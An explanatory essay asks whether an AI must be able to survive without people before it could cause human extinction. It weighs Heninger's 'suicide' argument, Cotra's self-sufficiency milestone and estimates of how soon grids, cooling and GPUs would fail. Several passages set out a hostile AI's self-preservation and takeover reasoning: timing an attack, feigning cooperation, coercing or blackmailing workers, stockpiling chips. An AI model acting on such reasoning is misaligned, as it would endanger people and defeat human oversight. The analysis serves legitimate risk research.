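# Whether an AI Must Be Able to Survive Without People Before It Could Cause Human Extinction

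## The question and the terms it needs

If every human died tomorrow and nothing else changed, the data centres that run today's AI systems would still have power at first, and the programs running there would continue their tasks. But nobody would be left to fuel the power stations, fix the cooling pumps or make new chips, so the machines would eventually stop.

People who write about the risks of AI draw opposite conclusions from this case. Some conclude that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself, so AI is unlikely to cause human extinction as long as it needs people. Others answer that an AI capable of killing eight billion people would have little trouble running power stations. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "needing people" and "AI catastrophe" can each mean several things.

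### What an AI system physically is

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for policymakers, the model consists of layers of simple processing nodes, loosely inspired by neurons, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between nodes. Developers find good values for the weights by training the model on an enormous number of examples, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

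Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it, but it does nothing until chips load the weights and calculate with them, which engineers call inference. Developers usually add other software around the model, such as a chat window, web access or tools for operating a computer, and the whole package is an AI system.

The chips sit in data centres, whose equipment the International Energy Agency (IEA) describes in *Energy demand from AI*. Servers, the computers that do the calculating, use about 60% of the electricity on average, and storage and networking equipment use roughly another 10%. Cooling uses from about 7% at the most efficient large sites to over 30% at less efficient ones. Data centres also have batteries and generators to bridge power cuts, and lighting and office equipment for the staff on site.

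AI has increased the power and cooling that data centres need. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a later IEA report, projects that by 2027 a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. It also says that a rack in an AI data centre has to shed as much heat as 30 gas boilers produce. Most data centre operators prefer to take their electricity from the public grid. A running AI therefore depends on power stations, transformers and power lines outside the data centre, and on the people who maintain them.

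### Why survival and power would be useful to an AI

An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its makers and people in general want. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is technically misaligned but no threat to anybody. Worries about extinction concern systems that would accept the loss of human control, or of human life, to get something else. Many of those worries start from one idea about means and ends.

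The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the idea in 2008. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he argued that any efficient goal-directed system would tend toward four subgoals, whatever its main goal: becoming more efficient, protecting its goal from changes, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. A system need not fear death to avoid shutdown, because being unplugged would stop its progress toward nearly any goal, such as finding a cancer drug. Philosophers call the general thesis instrumental convergence.

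People sometimes draw stronger conclusions from the thesis than it supports. Thorstad separates three claims of increasing strength: that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He thinks the leading arguments do not establish the strongest claim.

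J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test the thesis and found partial support for it. Even agents with randomly selected desires lean toward some kinds of choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve their present desires.

The likelihood of a dangerous misaligned AI is therefore still disputed. The question of dependence arises only if we suppose that such an AI exists. The question is then whether needing people would stop an AI that would otherwise gain by getting rid of them. Survival gives the AI a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off, but also a reason to spare anyone who keeps it running.

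### Extinction, collapse and takeover

In September 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. In the coverage that followed, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of doom, collected in the article include 99.99% (Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist), around 20% (Elon Musk) and 10% to 25% (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, speaking of a catastrophic outcome). These may not be estimates of the same event.

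Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis from October, offer a cleaner set of terms. They distinguish three endpoints:

- Human extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse: humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, though people may still be alive.
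- Permanent disempowerment: humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, together with any realistic means of getting it back. People could be numerous and prosperous all the while.

The endpoints can overlap, but none implies another. A disaster that killed billions would not cause extinction if anyone survived, and even a population that could no longer reproduce would not yet be extinct.

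In everyday usage, which is a little looser, "collapse" usually means that industry, trade and government break down while some people survive, and societies may recover. "Takeover" is close to disempowerment. It means that AI systems gain control over human affairs and people cannot take that control back, whether or not people survive.

Extinction requires more evidence than the other outcomes, and showing that AI could cause a collapse does not show that it could cause extinction. People live all over the planet, they differ in how much they rely on modern infrastructure, and some of them would adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that an AI-driven process that could devastate the world's institutions would still need another mechanism to kill all the survivors.

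### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a January post on Ajeya Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, supplies the usual definition of what it means for AI not to need people. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, wanted a milestone more concrete than "artificial general intelligence", a term so loose that people were already arguing over whether existing models met it. She proposed a self-sufficient AI population, which consists of AI systems, their chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if, were every human to die suddenly, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely".

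An AI population could fall short of this standard in different ways, and it helps to separate three levels of independence.

The lowest level is keeping existing machines running. Cotra compares this work to a living body's constant struggle against decay. With hardware like today's, swarms of robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips.

Repair can't sustain an AI population indefinitely, because AI chips wear out within years. The next level is replacing what fails. An AI population at this level can make new chips, transformers and robots at least as fast as the old ones break, which requires a working version of the industries that make them. It could hold its numbers steady for as long as its raw materials lasted.

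The highest level is growth. AIs could grow somewhat without factories by compressing themselves into smaller models or making their code more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same hardware. But those savings would run out. After that, according to Cotra, making more copies would require mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching circuits into the wafers, and constructing buildings and power sources for the finished chips. Growth over many orders of magnitude would also require new science. The AIs would have to find new sources of energy and materials as old ones ran out, cope with the heat and pollution from their industry, and guard against hazards such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra speculates that the hardware might eventually be microscopic machines, rather like bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from common elements.

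Cotra's definition belongs to this top level. An AI population that could maintain itself for centuries without expanding would not meet it, even though it would have outlived humanity.

Whether an AI meets the definition also depends on what people have built and installed, as well as on how able the AI is. The same model could exist in a world where robots under AI control already run the mines, chip factories and power stations, or in one where human crews still do that work. If everyone died, the AIs would probably carry on in the first world but might well fail in the second. Cotra gives the example that if people still built and maintained the power plants themselves, even AIs with all the necessary skill might struggle to build robots quickly enough to save the grid, although she allows that they might find some creative way round the problem.

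Cotra regards this feature as a strength because she expects companies to automate every stage of AI production soon after AI becomes capable of it. She and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about that in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee thinks the physical world changes far more slowly than she expects, and their forecasts for self-sufficient AI are decades apart.

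A sector can be heavily automated and still depend on people. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that modern farms would lose most of their output without machines, but that the tractors and harvesters would sit idle if people stopped farming tomorrow. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can first produce anything in a given sector without human help, however badly.

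Before an AI population is self-sufficient, its dependence on people varies with how many it needs and how skilled they have to be. In the debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI. She also suggested that an AI population might need only a thousand unskilled workers, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct them. Lee thought a thousand was far too few. Such a population would still not be self-sufficient, but somebody could discreetly coerce or recruit a few thousand people, which would be impossible with tens of millions.

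Takeover does not require self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did key physical jobs for them. If civilization collapsed, however, having human survivors would not be enough, because the AI systems would need working industry, and people living by subsistence farming could not keep chip factories running.

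### Three claims

The dependence argument holds that an AI which still needs people would destroy itself by killing them, and so would not, or could not, cause extinction. "Would not" and "could not" are separate claims, and they are easy to merge. AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they wiped out every last person, Cotra writes, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us". The sentence opens with a requirement, but the reason it gives is a cost. With the usual reply to the argument added, there are three claims to test:

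- The inability claim: an AI that depends on people could not complete human extinction.
- The unwillingness claim: an AI that depends on people would not choose to cause human extinction.
- The competence claim: any AI able to kill everyone could also sustain itself without them.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, makes the inability claim in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity. One is the ability to keep operating without human support, because killing everyone would take further action after society had begun to collapse. If he is right, a catastrophe caused by an AI without this ability would be self-limiting, meaning that it would destroy what the AI needed to continue and so end before extinction.

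AI Impacts, a research group, argues for the unwillingness claim instead, calling it "suicide" for an AI to kill everyone before it has secured its own supplies. This argument assumes the AI has long-term goals that its own destruction would frustrate.

The best-known statement of the competence claim is in *AGI Ruin*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He holds that a sufficiently powerful mind with any reasonable channel to the outside world would not find it difficult to reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the AI Impacts essay *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* argues more simply that an AI competent enough to kill everyone in an instant would also be competent enough to have secured its independence.

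These claims involve different levels of independence. The inability claim depends on whether the AI can keep enough machines running for as long as the killing takes, which might be days or decades. The unwillingness claim depends on whether the AI could keep replacing its hardware after that, for as long as it had goals to pursue.

The inability claim and the competence claim differ because self-sufficiency depends partly on what machines have been deployed, although they look equivalent on paper, since if no dependent AI can kill everyone, then any AI that can kill everyone is not dependent. The inability claim is about an AI that does not, at the time, have the machines it would need to do without people. The competence claim is usually about skill, and its defenders suppose that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would be clever enough to build or seize those machines. An AI might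 have the skill but lack the machines, and most of the disagreement is over what such an AI could do.

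## The argument that killing everyone would be suicide for the AI

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared losing a conflict with a very capable AI to everybody on Earth dropping dead "within the same second". Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied in May or June 2023 with *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. (TAI is transformative AI, or AI powerful enough to remake society.) Heninger pointed out that both sides can lose a conflict. He argued that if everyone in a society like today's dropped dead, the AI would probably fail too, so killing everyone would be suicide.

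He did not set the argument out in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. The AI has long-term goals.
2. It can achieve those goals only if it goes on existing.
3. To go on existing, it needs work that at present only people can do.
4. The AI knows this.
5. So the AI will not kill everyone until it can do the work itself.

Most of Heninger's evidence concerns the need for human work, above all in making chips. He puts the lifespan of the chips that AI runs on at about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and only a few companies can do each step. Their engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

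Heninger's post ends by claiming only that an AI that killed everyone before securing its supplies would risk destroying itself, which is a weaker claim than the word "suicide" suggests. AI Impacts (2023), in its newsletter for that quarter, similarly described current AI as too reliant on human infrastructure "to easily cause human extinction" without endangering itself. An AI with enough to gain might accept that risk even if it would not accept certain destruction.

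### Lee, Hinton and Cotra

Timothy B. Lee made much the same case in May 2023 in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in Understanding AI. He disputed the idea that greater intelligence automatically brings greater power. He gave the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible but could not build one alone. The Manhattan Project needed tens of thousands of workers and billions of dollars to finish the first bombs in 1945, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use them.

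Lee then considered a scenario from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI creates a virus that wipes out humanity. Lee granted for the sake of argument that the virus would work. The AI would still need some people alive, he wrote, because electricity and phone networks seem automatic to customers but need constant repairs by large staffs. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop, along with any AI connected to it. Lee argued that robots could not take over this work, because few if any robots in 2023 could fix an overhead power line or replace a failing server, and robots also relied on people for repairs.

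Lee accepted that this could change within a few decades, and that an AI takeover would then become more plausible. But he expected any takeover to be gradual, which would leave people plenty of time to change course.

Hinton accepted that AI would depend on people at first, but this did little to reassure him. Courthouse News reported that he told a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference by video that same month that AI "may keep us around for a while", because somebody has to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not". According to MIT Sloan, he also said it was conceivable that humanity is only "a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

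Another version of the argument, common in online discussion, describes AI and humanity as symbiotic. People would not exterminate all plants and animals, because they would starve, and an AI would not exterminate people for the same reason. The AI would depend more on people than they do on it, since humanity managed without AI until recently and could do so again, and a sensible AI would know this. But the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people keep the animals they need mostly on farms, and the number of horses fell steeply once cars and tractors could do their work.

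Ajeya Cotra's version of the argument requires an AI to be self-sufficient only before the last person dies. An AI could kill a great many people before then without endangering itself, provided it spared those who kept it running and the people they relied on. If tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, as Cotra guessed in a debate with Lee, the argument gives the AI a reason to spare tens of millions, but not most of humanity. Michael Vermeer's argument at RAND instead concerns whether a dependent AI could finish the killing once it had begun.

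### Testing the premises

Heninger is not sure of the first premise, that a transformative AI would have long-term goals, and he says his argument would not apply to an AI without them. But he adds that the usual reason for fearing such an AI would also be weaker, because an AI that does not care about the distant future has less reason to gather all the resources it can. This seems right about AIs that would kill to gain power, but it leaves out AIs that might kill for some other reason, such as a short-term instruction or a bad mistake.

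Even an AI with long-term goals might not need to survive to achieve them. Suppose that an AI wanted above all to end human suffering permanently, and chose to do it by killing everyone. It would achieve its goal when the last person died, and it would lose nothing if its power failed an hour later. The dependence argument holds for goals that need continuing effort, such as running an ever-growing industry or doing research for centuries. Most of the goals that people worry about are probably of this kind, since such goals give an AI a reason to want unlimited resources.

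For such goals, something must survive that will keep pursuing them, but it could be a copy or a successor. Hinton called digital intelligences "immortal" in his talk, and a model's weights can indeed outlast any particular machine. But the weights are useless unless someone keeps making machines to load them.

Heninger, Lee and Cotra all agree that AI at present needs human work. That could stop being true within fifteen years, even if nothing else in the argument changed. The claim also covers very different degrees of dependence. Without people, one AI might lose power within a day, while another might have enough working chips to last several years and use that time to rebuild from what people left behind.

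The AI would almost certainly know that it depended on people. Any system able to plan how to kill everyone could work out that people run the power stations, and developers train their models on huge amounts of human writing, including essays like Heninger's. But the AI might not know how well it would manage alone. It might be confident that it understood chip-making and still be wrong. Much of Heninger's case depends on this uncertainty, because he thinks an AI with a long future to lose would not risk it on skills it had never tried out.

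The argument also needs a premise that Heninger leaves unstated: that waiting gives the AI a better chance of surviving to pursue its goals. Suppose an AI cares only about whether it will be around to pursue its goals. Let *p* be the probability that it could sustain itself if it killed everyone now, and *q* the probability that it would survive, with its goals intact, if it cooperated until it no longer needed people. If survival is worth the same to it either way, the AI does better to wait whenever *q* is greater than *p*.

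Heninger gives good reasons to think that *p* is low at present. He does not discuss *q*, which depends on what people would do in the meantime. They might shut the AI down, train it to have different goals, or build a competitor. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay on the motives of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), emphasizes the last of these dangers, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another.

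The comparison can favour either waiting or attacking. An AI that puts *q* at 90% should wait, even if it rates its chances of running the world's industry alone at 80%. An AI that expects its developers to delete it next month might put *q* at 1%, and then a *p* of 2% would be enough to favour attacking. In practice, an AI in that position would have other options, such as bargaining or copying itself to computers elsewhere, which would often be better than attacking or waiting. Still, the dependence argument is more convincing for an AI whose position is fairly secure than for one under immediate threat.

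### Ways round the problem

Heninger responds to three versions of the objection that a sufficiently capable AI would find a way around its dependence on people.

One objection is that the AI could work out how to do everything by itself. Heninger replies that perhaps it could, but it could not be confident of this without trying. Nearly everyone has hands physically capable of any manual craft, he argues, yet learning a particular craft is still hard. Likewise, an AI with excellent robot bodies would not automatically know how to make chips with them. His reply rests on the same doubt as *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), published a few weeks earlier, which questioned the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited.

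Lee later defended his position in the debate with Cotra by imagining that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies would by then have trained AI on those specialist skills, because automating them is profitable, and that a generally capable AI could start badly and improve by trial and error. If everyone were already dead, though, that trial and error would have to produce working chips before the AI's existing ones wore out.

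An AI would be safer if it practised surviving without people before killing them. Heninger replies that people could detect this much more easily than they could detect an AI lying about its goals, because a chip factory or a private electricity grid is hard to hide. People might ask an AI to show that it could reproduce itself, for example by designing self-copying spacecraft, but Heninger thinks the danger of such a request would be obvious.

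Lee made a similar argument when readers of his Understanding AI essay suggested that a rich AI could pay for an army. He wrote that almost any large factory in the developed world needs a permit, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. Workers would become suspicious, and some would go to the government. An AI that built on a remote island would first need to build ports and airports, and the deliveries would attract attention. Lee thought that small workshops scattered around the world might escape notice but could produce only small arms, not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

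These replies are good if the AI has to practise in secret, but weak if its owners have it run factories and power stations, because it would then practise openly and with everyone's approval. Lee more or less conceded this to another reader, agreeing that people who put AI in charge of everything would be in trouble if it turned against them. Heninger's reply therefore depends on people continuing to be alarmed by an AI that runs its own supply chain, and companies have strong commercial reasons to see such an AI as progress.

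Heninger also considers an AI that enslaves the people with the relevant skills, or persuades them to cooperate, until it has learned those skills itself. He allows that this is possible, but replies that the AI would need all of the relevant people, who live in many countries and may hold very different beliefs. Winning them all over would be much harder than winning over a small, chosen group. Lee argues that an AI might trick a few gullible people into sending it money, but that it would need loyal accomplices who would work for months or years and keep the secret from their families.

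Several of Lee's readers thought that an AI could manage without people's loyalty. People already hire strangers over the internet to do jobs in other cities, and an AI with money could do the same. It could also break into someone's email and blackmail them. One reader said that Amazon's warehouse workers already follow a computer's instructions about what to pack, so an AI that took over a warehouse could have them send out drones. The same reader said that an AI in control of Google Maps could cause traffic jams wherever it chose. Lee found these examples interesting but had trouble seeing how an AI would use traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones to take control of the world.

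Heninger's reply also leaves out that the specialists already come to work every day. The AI has to persuade them only once they know what it is doing, so the longer it can hide its intentions, the less persuading it has to do. In any case, an AI that keeps engineers captive has taken over but has not caused extinction, because it still needs some people alive. Anyone who raises this objection accepts that the AI would have to delay killing everyone, and disputes only how well people would live in the meantime.

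Finally, Heninger considers the objection that the AI might not care whether it doomed itself. He admits that people sometimes commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar. He thinks this deserves attention but is less of a worry than beings that kill to increase their power.

### Would an AI able to kill everyone be able to survive?

In the first comment under Heninger's post, a reader argues that he exaggerates the difficulties because he never imagines being the AI and wanting to solve them, and so misses "obvious partial mitigations". It isn't hard to think of some. The AI could stockpile chips before acting, or run fewer at a time so that the spares lasted longer. It could switch to older kinds of chip that are easier to make. It could also leave some technicians alive.

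This is a fair criticism of the post, which considers the AI's options one at a time and finds a drawback in each. An AI could combine them, and only one combination would need to work. The commenter still agrees with Heninger's main point, that a power-seeking AI would need the Earth to remain habitable for people for more than zero days, but says the interesting question is how many more. Heninger does not try to answer that, and nobody could from his premises alone.

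Defenders of the competence claim object that Heninger has misunderstood the scenario he is criticising, because an AI that could make everyone drop dead in the same second would already be independent of people. They are right about Yudkowsky's scenario. His remark about the same second ends a passage in which the AI has already built machinery that copies itself without human industry. Heninger quotes only the remark, and assumes that everything else is "something like our current society". Yudkowsky does not explain how this machinery would keep the AI's own computers going, but machinery that versatile could presumably make computers too. Because the two men are describing different events, Heninger may be right that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone tomorrow, and Yudkowsky may also be right that an AI would not try until it had its own means of production.

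The competence claim is generally harder to defend. It is plausible if the AI kills people with the same technology that would support it afterwards, as in Yudkowsky's story. It is much less plausible in the scenario that Lee borrowed from Bostrom, where the AI tricks someone into making a virus in an existing laboratory. If the virus worked, the AI would have shown great skill in biology and deception, but it would be no closer to being able to replace an electrical transformer. To survive, it would need thousands of different industrial processes to keep working for years, whereas killing everyone requires one destructive process to succeed, perhaps only once.

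Defenders of the claim can answer that an AI clever enough to design such a virus would also foresee the problem with the transformers and hold the virus back until it had solved that problem. That may be so, but this answer repeats the dependence argument. It gives a reason why an AI with good judgement would choose to wait, but doesn't show that an AI would be unable to act sooner. A less careful AI might still kill everyone and then break down.

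Both camps expect a prudent AI to make sure it can survive without people before it kills everyone. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful enough AI would find this easy, and he sees no reason to expect it to happen slowly enough for people to react. Lee thinks it would take decades and that people would see it coming.

### What follows if the argument works

If all the premises are true, including the one about waiting, a prudent AI with hostile plans would put off killing everyone until it could manage without people. The argument gives no reason to think that an AI does or doesn't have such plans. An AI that is fond of people and an AI that regards them purely as maintenance staff would each take care to keep the power engineers alive while it depended on them, and each might be helpful and polite to them. People could not tell the two apart from this behaviour, so an AI's cooperation during the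 years of dependence is not evidence of what it would do later.

*But why would the AI kill us?* describes two motives that would remain once an AI no longer needed people. It could use the materials and energy of the living world as well as the sun's, without having to choose between them, and it might want to prevent people from building a rival. The argument about resources depends on the AI having goals that are unrelated to human welfare and that more resources would help it achieve. An AI that cared even slightly about people might leave them alone, but it would do so because it cared, not because it had once needed power engineers.

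An AI that depends on people also has a motive to end that dependence. If survival is useful for almost any goal, then so is being able to survive without help. Similarly, Uber relied on human drivers for years while it paid engineers to develop cars that would not need them. In her post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects that if a current model attempted a takeover, it would take steps towards greater self-sufficiency, and people could look for signs of those steps. She adds that developers should put safety measures in place before a self-sufficient AI population appears.

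If the argument is right, how much time people have depends on how soon machines can take over the work that people now do for AI. Lee concluded in 2023 that people would have plenty of time to change course, because he expected capable robots to be decades away. Someone who accepted every step of the argument but expected such robots within five years would conclude that people had very little time.

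## What would stop working if people disappeared, and how soon

Jeffrey Heninger argued that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone, but he did not estimate how long the AI would survive afterwards. The parts of the AI supply chain would fail at very different speeds. Most of the electricity grid would probably be down within a day, while many AI chips would still work ten years later if they had power.

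In the simplest case, everyone dies at once, and the AI has made no preparations and has no robots that can do repairs.

### The electricity grid

Electricity supply and demand must match from second to second. Automatic controls correct small mismatches, but people decide which power stations to run, keep voltages within limits and work around faults. When a winter storm hit Texas in February 2021, heating demand rose as the cold disabled power plants. As Crump (2022) explains in *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*, operators had to disconnect customers because the state could not generate enough power.

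A power grid can collapse quickly even with its operators at work. On 28 April 2025, generators supplying 2.2 gigawatts in southern Spain disconnected within 20 seconds, according to a timeline from EPRI (2025), a US electricity research institute. The Spanish and Portuguese systems collapsed six seconds later, based on the time reported by the trade publication Enlit World. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found no single cause. Problems with voltage control and the loss of some generators drove voltages up, which made more generators disconnect. Even with engineers available, restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

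How soon an unattended grid would fail depends partly on its power stations. The Straight Dope column *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* estimates how long stations in the United States and Canada would run with nobody in the control room. The column is informal, but SDStaff Una, the engineer who wrote it under that name, had spent many months in power-plant control rooms and also consulted nuclear operators and gas experts.

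| Type of power station | Time it might run unattended | What would probably stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | Unanswered alarms, or bunkers that nobody refills |
| Gas | 1 to 3 days | Falling pressure in the pipelines |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A fault or safety check that needs an operator |
| Hydroelectric | Days to weeks | An equipment fault |

Coal power stations would stop soonest because they need constant attention. Bulldozers push the coal onto conveyors, which carry it to bunkers that hold roughly 8 to 24 hours' supply. Operators must also respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Nuclear stations can run for about 500 days between refuelings, and a dam may hold weeks or months of water, so running out of fuel or water would not be the first thing to stop them.

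The grid would fail sooner than its most durable stations, because each station that disconnects puts more strain on the rest. In the North American blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours despite operators' efforts to contain it. Una expects scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours of everyone's disappearance. Within 24 hours, most of the United States and Canada would have no power, except for a few areas near hydroelectric dams.

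Una was writing when coal supplied about half of American electricity. Coal's share is now much smaller, so the first failures might come somewhat later. The growth of wind and solar power would help less than one might expect, because most solar installations shut down as soon as they lose the grid, as a commenter notes in the forum thread *How long would electricity, TV, etc. keep going if all people disappeared?* They are designed to do this, partly to protect repair crews from lines that should be dead. Wind farms that rely on the grid to set their timing would stop too. Solar equipment can also disconnect before the grid fails. On the day of the Iberian collapse, many solar inverters, which convert the panels' current for the grid, switched off because of high voltage, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*.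 An AI could use the panels only after something had rewired them.

All these times assume that nobody is operating the controls, but an AI might be able to do so itself, since much of the equipment is computerised. Una describes what human operators would do if they had warning: split the grid into islands, cut off most customers and disable the less important alarms. An AI could do the same, and it wouldn't need to keep any customers supplied. This way, nuclear stations might run for a year or more, and hydroelectric stations until some essential part broke. Coal stations keep 45 to 60 days of coal on site, but most of it would go unused because software can't drive an ordinary bulldozer. An AI that had gained control of a dam and the lines leading from it could therefore have power for months, but it would have to arrange this beforehand.

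### Backup power and cooling

When the grid fails, batteries power a data centre until its diesel generators start. Backup generators can run for days to months on their stored fuel, according to Vocal, a site that publishes amateur writers. Days seems more realistic for an AI data centre, which can use as much electricity as a town and would need enormous tanks to run for months. The AI could make the fuel last longer by switching off most of its chips. Cutting its total power use to a tenth would make the fuel last roughly ten times as long.

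Without cooling, running chips would overheat and shut down within minutes. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied the hardware of Delta, a system in Illinois with 1,056 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI. Water from a shared supply cools the GPUs through separate loops, and kept them at around 40°C on average and always below 50°C.

How long a cooling system would run unattended depends on its design. Cooling towers that evaporate water would stop soon after the water mains lost pressure, perhaps within days. A sealed loop could run until a pump failed or a leak drained it, which might take months.

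Weaker cooling would also damage GPUs, even if it never stopped completely. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a study of a machine that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran for nearly seven years, found that the GPUs' reliability depended on how well they shed heat. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the same machine, found that GPUs at the top of each cabinet were less likely to survive than those at the bottom.

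### Servers and network equipment

If power and cooling lasted, the equipment inside the data centre would fail piece by piece. Large clusters already break down often. If each network link lasts five years on average, or about 44,000 hours, a cluster with 100,000 links will lose one about every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between AI chips, cites a similar estimate that a training job on 100,000 GPUs would suffer its first failure in under half an hour. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) also gives roughly 30 minutes for a cluster of that size.

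Hardware faults would disrupt a stranded AI less than these figures suggest. Training makes thousands of chips work in lockstep, so one broken part can leave all of them idle. An AI that was running but not training could split into many copies, each on far fewer chips, so a fault would stop only the copy using the broken part.

Software can also work around many faults. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two clusters at Meta that check the health of their servers every five minutes. If a server fails a serious check, the system removes it and restarts its work on another. But the faulty server stays out of use until somebody fixes it, which nobody would do after an extinction.

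Network equipment would probably hold up well. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where each month 0.057% of the links between servers and switches fail and 0.051% of those switches crash or suffer critical errors. At that rate, about 7% of the links would fail within ten years. A broken switch does more harm than a broken link because it can cut off every server attached to it, though some crashed switches would only need restarting.

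Servers are less durable. IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and many of the failures required repairs by the vendor. If each failure permanently disabled a server, half the servers would be gone in one to three years.

That reading is pessimistic, because many faults disappear after a reset. On Delta, Cui and colleagues counted 14,821 critical errors among 448 A100 GPUs, a model from 2020, over about two and a half years. The operators had to replace only four. Some recoveries were slow, including one that took 23 hours, but most of the work was resetting GPUs and rebooting servers. An AI with administrator access could do much of that through software alone.

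### Do AI chips last five to seven years?

Heninger estimates that GPUs last about five to seven years. Other estimates range from one year to nine, largely because some measure how long a chip works before it breaks, while others measure how long it takes before its owner would make more money by replacing it.

Companies often replace chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that each new generation does more computing per watt, so an operator with a limited power supply can earn more by using it for new chips. Companies also spread a chip's cost over several years in their accounts, and investors disagree about whether the big technology firms have chosen too many years. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that the accounting could be wrong even if old chips still work. Neither consideration would matter to an AI after human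 extinction, because it would have no newer chips to buy and no profits to report.

Chips can physically last longer than seven years. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google's cloud service retired its last P100 GPUs nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. Neither company retired the chips because they had stopped working. According to Goedecke, Google has said that it has eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, running at full utilisation, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server.

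The evidence for very short GPU lifespans is weaker. In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov reported an unnamed Google architect's estimate of one to three years. A SpaceDaily article reports that some industry critics expect two or three years, and mentions a 9% annual failure rate at Meta.

That 9% comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. TrendForce reports that in 54 days, GPU faults interrupted training 148 times and memory faults 72 times. At that rate, there would be about 1,490 faults in a year, or 9 for every 100 GPUs. But as Zeoli points out, Meta counted interruptions rather than dead chips, and a restart clears most memory errors.

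Replacements are a better guide to how often chips die. Delta's operators replaced four of its 448 A100s in 895 days, or about 0.4% a year, and two of its 608 newer H100s in 146 days, or about 0.8% a year. Six replacements is a small sample, and these chips were fairly young and in use only about half the time. But heavier use does not necessarily ruin chips. Oak Ridge ran more than 27,000 V100s at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and according to Zeoli only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip cannot correct.

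Titan did much worse. *SSH-Net* counts 4,220 GPUs that failed at least once, out of 19,319. The original study covered more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation, so the failure rate was roughly 4% a year. This rate may be too low for an abandoned machine, because Titan's operators had been replacing the GPUs they thought most likely to fail. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that the operators had replaced about 8,500 by early 2017.

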